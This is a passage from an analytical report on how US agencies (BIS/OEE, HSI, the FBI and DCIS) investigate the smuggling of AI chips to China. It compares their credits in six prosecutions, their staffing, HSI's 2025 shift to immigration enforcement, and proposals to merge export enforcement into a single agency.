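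They may still have done a great deal. Both affidavits come from OEE agents, who would have known their own office's work best, and many passages refer only to "agents." Fox also warns that the affidavit leaves out much of what investigators know, since it only has to show probable cause. The relabeling worker was arrested on May 29 for entering the country illegally and became an important source against Gong. Neither affidavit names the arresting agency, but HSI is a plausible candidate because it is part of ICE, which handles immigration offenses. Hsu's payments also passed through several Asian countries, and HSI's or the FBI's overseas staff might have helped to trace them.

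The official credit is incomplete even for OEE. It lists only the Dallas office, but O'Neill, who swore the complaint against Gong, works in New York.

### Five other cases

The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) credits HSI, DCIS and BIS, in that order, for a Florida case. It does not credit the FBI. The indictment names Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. They allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled any property, to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments delivered 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The release does not say which agency stopped them.

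In a Georgia case, the suspects never obtained any chips. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English claimed to represent a Thai company and ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023. Of those servers, 600 contained chips that needed a license for export to China. English, who allegedly worked with Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, paid over $20 million toward the order. The California supplier became suspicious when English asked it to copy Kelly and Zheng into an email discussion of compliance, because Zheng's company was based in China and nobody from the Thai company was included. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai customer, and the sale collapsed. A second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

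The companies' checks did more than any agency to keep these servers out of China. Investigators from BIS, DCIS, HSI and the FBI gathered evidence of the alleged plot, including a text message in which Zheng told Kelly, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Agents arrested Zheng on March 22, 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later.

The Justice Department credits only BIS and the FBI with investigating the 2025 case of ALX Solutions, a California company. Prosecutors accuse Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of illegally shipping AI chips to China. Investigators searched the company's office and seized the suspects' phones, which contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade export controls.

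A case linked to the server maker Supermicro is far larger. Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that in March prosecutors charged a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and two others, including a Supermicro co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026) reported that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to a court filing of October 9. When the Justice Department announced the charges, the prosecutor thanked the FBI and the Commerce Department. Such thanks are weaker evidence of who took part than an investigative credit, so they do not show whether HSI helped.

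Agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns the California company EarthMade Computer, on October 1, 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes officials from the FBI, DCIS and BIS, but this does not prove that HSI was absent. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reported that Lui allegedly routed servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using false documents about who would receive them. According to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024. Lui faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

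### How the agencies' roles compare

| Case | Value or number of chips | Agencies | Decisive step | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | At least $160 million bought or sought; about $50 million reached China | Credited: OEE, HSI, FBI | BIS's undercover operation in New Jersey | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty |
| Tampa | 400 A100s exported; ten supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Credited: HSI, DCIS, BIS | Two shipments stopped, agency not named | Four people charged, November 2025 |
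| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million order, never completed | Credited: BIS, DCIS, HSI, FBI | Companies' checks on the buyer; text messages | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| ALX Solutions | No total established | Credited: BIS, FBI | Search of the office and phones | Two people arrested, 2025 |
| Supermicro-linked | About $2.5 billion in servers | Thanked: FBI, Commerce | Not established | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; two others charged |
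| Lui | More than $300 million in servers | Quoted: FBI, DCIS, BIS | Not established; the indictment cites $176 million in payments | Arrested, October 2026 |

BIS or its parent department, Commerce, appears in all six cases. Of the four cases with credited investigators, HSI appears in three, the FBI in three and DCIS in two. This supports the idea that BIS is the constant partner while the others vary, but the sample is small and includes only cases that prosecutors chose to bring and publicize. An investigation that HSI pursued alone, or that two agencies ruined by interfering with each other, might never produce a press release.

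BIS is also involved in these cases partly because it supplies the license determinations. A credit to "BIS" that doesn't mention OEE might therefore reflect anything from a full investigation by its agents to expert support from its licensing staff. Gatekeeper is stronger evidence that OEE was important, because the affidavits show OEE agents running the undercover operation and detaining the goods.

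The involvement of the FBI and HSI is harder to explain. A link to China's military ambitions doesn't always bring in the FBI, which isn't credited in the Tampa case even though the indictment discusses those ambitions at length. Geography might matter more, since HSI is credited in the Texas, Florida and Georgia cases but not in the California case of ALX Solutions. That would fit GAO's 2012 finding that cooperation depended heavily on local personalities, though four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

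The credits also don't reliably show which agency led. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said "The FBI's investigation revealed" about both Lui and the Supermicro-linked defendants, but an FBI official would probably describe a joint case that way even if Commerce had started it. The credits don't show whether the agencies worked together from the start or learned of each other's work halfway through, or whether they disagreed about when to make an arrest.

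### Whether the center is visible in these cases

Neither of the Gatekeeper affidavits mentions the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, nor do the Justice Department's releases on Gatekeeper, the Tampa company, and Zheng, Kelly and English. Officials quoted in two of the releases praise cooperation between agencies, but these documents contain no direct evidence that the center helped.

If an affidavit doesn't mention that the Export Enforcement Coordination Center checked for overlapping investigations, that is weak evidence that the Center didn't check. An affidavit has to show probable cause that a suspect committed a crime, and such a check has no bearing on that. Agents also have reason to keep these checks private, because a match might reveal another agency's open case.

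The documents show another possible channel for coordination through the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section of the Justice Department's National Security Division. Its lawyers worked on the Gatekeeper, Tampa and Georgia prosecutions. They could compare cases brought in different states, but they may not learn of a case until agents have spent months on it.

An early check for overlapping investigations could have mattered in Gatekeeper because the suspects were in Texas, New York and Virginia and the investigators came from several offices of three agencies. The affidavits do not include the dates when each agency opened its investigation, so they do not show whether the agencies ever overlapped without knowing it.

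## Staffing, priorities and proposals to merge the agencies

The Export Enforcement Coordination Center can tell agents that their cases overlap, but it relies on their agencies to investigate. The results of a joint chip case therefore depend partly on how many agents OEE, HSI and the FBI assign to export work. OEE is small and works only on export enforcement. HSI and the FBI are many times larger, but they can move agents to other crimes and do not publish how many work on exports.

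### How many agents investigate exports

The best comparison of the three agencies' staffing covers fiscal 2010 and is in GAO's 2012 report. OEE had 95 investigators on export cases and another 39 staff available for analysis. HSI had about 6,700 investigators and the FBI had 12,092 agents, but those totals cover every crime the two agencies investigate. HSI's figure for export work was not public, and the FBI's was classified.

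Later figures are harder to compare because they count different things.

| Agency | Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEE | Fiscal 2010 | 95 | Investigators on export cases |
| OEE | December 2014 | 110 | Special agents |
| BIS Export Enforcement | Fiscal 2024 | 247 | Funded positions, including analysts and vacancies |
| HSI | Fiscal 2010 | About 6,700 | Investigators, all crimes |
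| HSI | March 2025 | 7,100 | Special agents, all crimes |
| FBI | Fiscal 2010 | 12,092 | Agents, all crimes |

OEE's director in 2014, Douglas Hassebrock, told Bartlett and Poling that 110 agents were too few to carry out its mission fully. The office has probably grown since then. GAO's June 2025 review of BIS found that Export Enforcement, which contains OEE, grew from 171 positions in fiscal 2013 to 247 in fiscal 2024. But Export Enforcement also employs analysts and staff who enforce anti-boycott rules, so it has fewer than 247 agents. About 9% of BIS's positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. GAO described the vacancies as evenly spread, which suggests Export Enforcement had roughly 20.

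In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the administration asked for almost 200 more agents, which would probably at least double OEE's force. The request does not guarantee the money. New agents also take well over a year to train, so even someone who joined in early 2026 would still be learning the job.

BIS also has no long-term workforce plan. According to GAO, it last made one in 2016, stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and no longer employs the people who worked on it. Meanwhile, the bureau's licensing side barely grew, from 217 positions to 218. This could become a problem for chip cases, because more agents may mean more requests for license determinations.

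OEE's small size has led it to work more closely with the other agencies. In 2012 it wanted new offices in Atlanta, Cincinnati, Phoenix and Portland but had no budget approval for them. Bartlett and Poling found that by 2015 OEE agents were working in the FBI's offices in all four cities. An agent with a desk at the FBI may hear about an overlapping case without the center's help.

Commerce had even less coverage abroad. It had export control officers in six locations in 2012, and the one in Singapore also covered Malaysia and Indonesia. In several cases since then, smugglers have allegedly sent Nvidia chips through Singapore and Malaysia.

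HSI has more people to draw on, but it must divide them between export cases and other work. GAO reported that ICE ranked its field offices by threat and assigned more export agents to those with higher threats. In 2010, after finding that some field managers struggled to balance competing priorities, ICE also created counterproliferation centers in selected cities, with staff who worked only on illegal exports. The centers should have helped keep agents on export cases when other work was also pressing, but it is unclear whether they still do.

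### HSI's shift to immigration enforcement

HSI moved a large part of its workforce to immigration enforcement in 2025. *Thousands of agents diverted to Trump immigration crackdown* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2025), a reprinted Reuters report, said in March that scores of agents who specialized in child exploitation had already been reassigned. Such agents had typically played little part in routine immigration enforcement. *A Realignment for Homeland Security Investigations* (Levinson-Waldman, 2023) had argued instead that HSI claimed to focus on major transnational crime while busying itself with routine immigration work.

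The best measure of the change comes from the Homeland Security inspector general, as reported in States Newsroom's *Fentanyl seizures plummeted as Trump administration shifted focus to immigration* (2026). HSI's hours on immigration enforcement rose by more than 1.7 million in fiscal 2025, an increase of over 800% and roughly a year's work for 800 people. This implies that HSI recorded only about 200,000 immigration hours the year before, which fits the Reuters account better than Levinson-Waldman's if agents labeled their hours accurately.

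One HSI office told the inspector general that about 99% of its work was on immigration. Hours on fentanyl cases fell by more than 250,000, or 31%. That decline could account for only about a seventh of the new immigration hours, so most of the time must have come from other investigations, overtime or additional staff. Some of it may have been taken from export cases, but the published findings do not include that information.

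According to internal data that *The New York Times* reviewed and Latin Times summarized, HSI's civil immigration arrests rose from about 5,000 in fiscal 2024 to more than 94,500 in fiscal 2025. New narcotics investigations fell by 15%, and HSI opened considerably fewer of what it calls "significant cases." Reader Supported News' *Homeland Security Missions Falter Amid Focus on Deportations*, a repost of another *Times* investigation, described agents being reassigned in rotations.

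In August 2026, Elkind, Fifield and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Trump's Unprecedented Effort to Prosecute Noncitizen Voters Fell Apart* that current and former agents said critical investigations had languished as HSI turned to noncitizen voting. By then, the wider crackdown on such voting had led to charges against 41 people.

The government rejects much of this criticism. HSI's acting leader, John Condon, called the increase in immigration arrests a "monumental achievement." White House spokeswoman Abigail Jackson said the data showed success, accused the *Times* of "cherry-picking," and argued that figures for particular crimes can fluctuate from year to year. Administration officials also maintain that immigration enforcement helps fight crime and protect national security. HSI's total criminal arrests rose by 41%, though about 12,000 of those arrests had no crime type recorded.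 On fentanyl, however, ICE agreed with the inspector general that HSI should review its staffing, and expected to finish the review by June 2027.

### Whether the shift affected chip cases

No public figure seems to show how many of the reassigned agents came from export work, or whether any chip case was delayed or dropped as a result. The closest example involving HSI's agents comes from the *Times*, which found, according to Latin Times, that Homeland Security had diverted agents from cases including illicit sales of Iranian oil. Such sanctions cases can involve front companies and hidden buyers, much like chip smuggling, but they are not export control cases.

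The Justice Department may have lost expertise that matters more directly to chip cases. The Niskanen Center's *The impact of reassigning 6700 federal workers to immigration* reports that the department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section lost a third of its personnel. Lawyers from that section worked on the Gatekeeper, Tampa and Georgia chip prosecutions. The section's losses do not show that HSI neglected exports, because its lawyers are not HSI agents.

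There is some evidence that HSI kept working on chip cases. The Justice Department credited it in all three of those cases, and much of Gatekeeper's fieldwork took place between February and June 2025, after the shift had begun. The credits do not show how many agents HSI contributed or whether it would have done more in another year.

Export investigations take two to three years on average, according to ICE documents that GAO reviewed, which probably makes them vulnerable to rotations. Rotations could also leave HSI with stalled cases that still show up as matches at the center, as Commerce's stalled chip cases might. This has not been documented.

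### Why arrest counts mislead

Without staffing figures, it is tempting to compare the agencies by their arrests. GAO published totals for fiscal 2006 to 2010:

| Outcome | ICE | OEE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 1,498 | 116 | About 13 to 1 |
| Indictments | 1,177 | 222 | About 5 to 1 |
| Convictions | 859 | 156 | About 6 to 1 |

These totals have the same flaws as the fiscal 2010 arrest counts. ICE's totals include military cases and probably some of OEE's own, so adding the two agencies' totals together would overstate enforcement.

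The ratio depends heavily on which outcome is counted. Counting only arrests makes OEE look less productive than it was, because it had almost twice as many indictments as arrests. The difference may arise because prosecutors can indict a company, or a buyer in China whom American agents cannot arrest.

Even the number of convictions is uncertain. ICE reported 221 in fiscal 2010 and OEE reported 31, but Justice Department data for that year showed only 56 people or companies convicted of export crimes. Justice counted only cases charged under two laws, so its figure would have excluded someone convicted only of smuggling. ICE may have used a much broader definition.

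GAO warned that arrest targets might encourage agents to pursue less significant cases. An agent who arrests three small resellers would score higher than one who spends three years finding their supplier. Both agencies were developing measures that gave more weight to long investigations. Arrest counts also exclude administrative penalties, of which Commerce reported more than $25.4 million in fiscal 2010.

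### The plan to move OEE's agents into Homeland Security

The Obama administration wanted to reduce the overlap by moving OEE's criminal investigators from Commerce into "a single dedicated export enforcement unit" at ICE. The proposal was part of a wider reform of export controls that Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2010. The move was planned for the reform's final phase, which needed legislation and would also have created a single licensing agency responsible for administrative enforcement.

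The best argument for the merger was that agents who share a boss are less likely to ruin each other's cases. A merged unit would have combined OEE's knowledge of the regulations with HSI's border searches, overseas offices and close relationship with CBP. It could also have settled disputes by order, which the center cannot do. However, the FBI would have kept its jurisdiction, so the number of competing agencies would have fallen from three to two.

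Bartlett and Poling thought the merger would sacrifice too much expertise. They wanted export agents to work in the same agency as the licensing officers, even if Congress created a new agency. Mark Menefee, a former director of OEE, warned them that HSI agents could be reassigned to other priorities, such as immigration or child pornography. OEE officials had also told GAO they feared that the government would pursue fines less actively if different agencies handled criminal and administrative cases, which are often linked.

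Several federal prosecutors told Bartlett and Poling that competition between agencies led to arrests that would not otherwise have happened. One senior prosecutor said that if HSI did not want to look at some records, prosecutors could ask the FBI instead. The administration had defended moving less sensitive military goods onto Commerce's control list by citing Commerce's more than 100 dedicated agents, but it planned to take those agents away from Commerce later.

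Opponents also cited failed attempts to merge the Drug Enforcement Administration into the FBI in 1982, 1985 and 1993. Critics in 1993 feared that a specialized force would lose its expertise and have to compete for money inside a much larger agency. Bartlett and Poling accepted that the comparison was imperfect, partly because both agencies were already in the Justice Department.

The proposed merger never happened, and GAO's 2025 review still placed the special agents in Commerce. By then ECRA had weakened the case for moving them by giving OEE most of the powers it had lacked. In March 2024, HSI and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to cooperate more closely as separate agencies. ICE's *HSI, US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security Sign New* (2024) announced an agreement to use additional authorities under ECRA in export investigations. ICE has since archived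 the announcement under a general notice that such pages do not reflect current practice, so it is unclear whether the agreement is still in use.

Menefee's warning looks stronger after 2025. If OEE's agents had belonged to HSI, DHS could have sent them to immigration duty along with everyone else. Leaving them in Commerce carries a different risk, because Commerce officials acknowledged to Bartlett and Poling that some people saw export enforcement as contrary to the department's job of promoting exports. If the recent allegations that Commerce's leaders obstructed chip investigations are correct, that conflict has already done damage.

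### Current proposals

More recent proposals would keep OEE in Commerce. In 2025, GAO recommended that Commerce develop a long-term workforce plan, and Commerce agreed. Such a plan would not change how the agencies divide the work, but it could help BIS determine how many agents and licensing officers it needs as its list of controls grows.

The national security think tank CNAS (2021) concluded that HSI's position inside ICE complicated its relations with other parts of government. It called for stronger DHS leadership in deciding which investigations should come first. Levinson-Waldman urged Congress and DHS to clarify HSI's mission and limit its surveillance powers. Either reform might make HSI a more predictable partner in chip cases, though neither was designed for that purpose.

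Congress may also look into what HSI stopped doing. In July 2025, Wyden (2025), a Democratic senator, asked the inspector general to investigate reports that HSI had abandoned serious cases, particularly those involving child sexual abuse. In *What Congress Needs to Ask About the Investigations That Went Dark*, Houser (2026), a former ICE chief of staff, calls for the next Congress to examine the diverted investigations more broadly. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and will be able to compel testimony and records. For export enforcement, the most useful record would be the hours HSI spent on export cases before and after January 2025. ICE was already using those hours to decide staffing when GAO reviewed it in 2012, so the figures probably exist.
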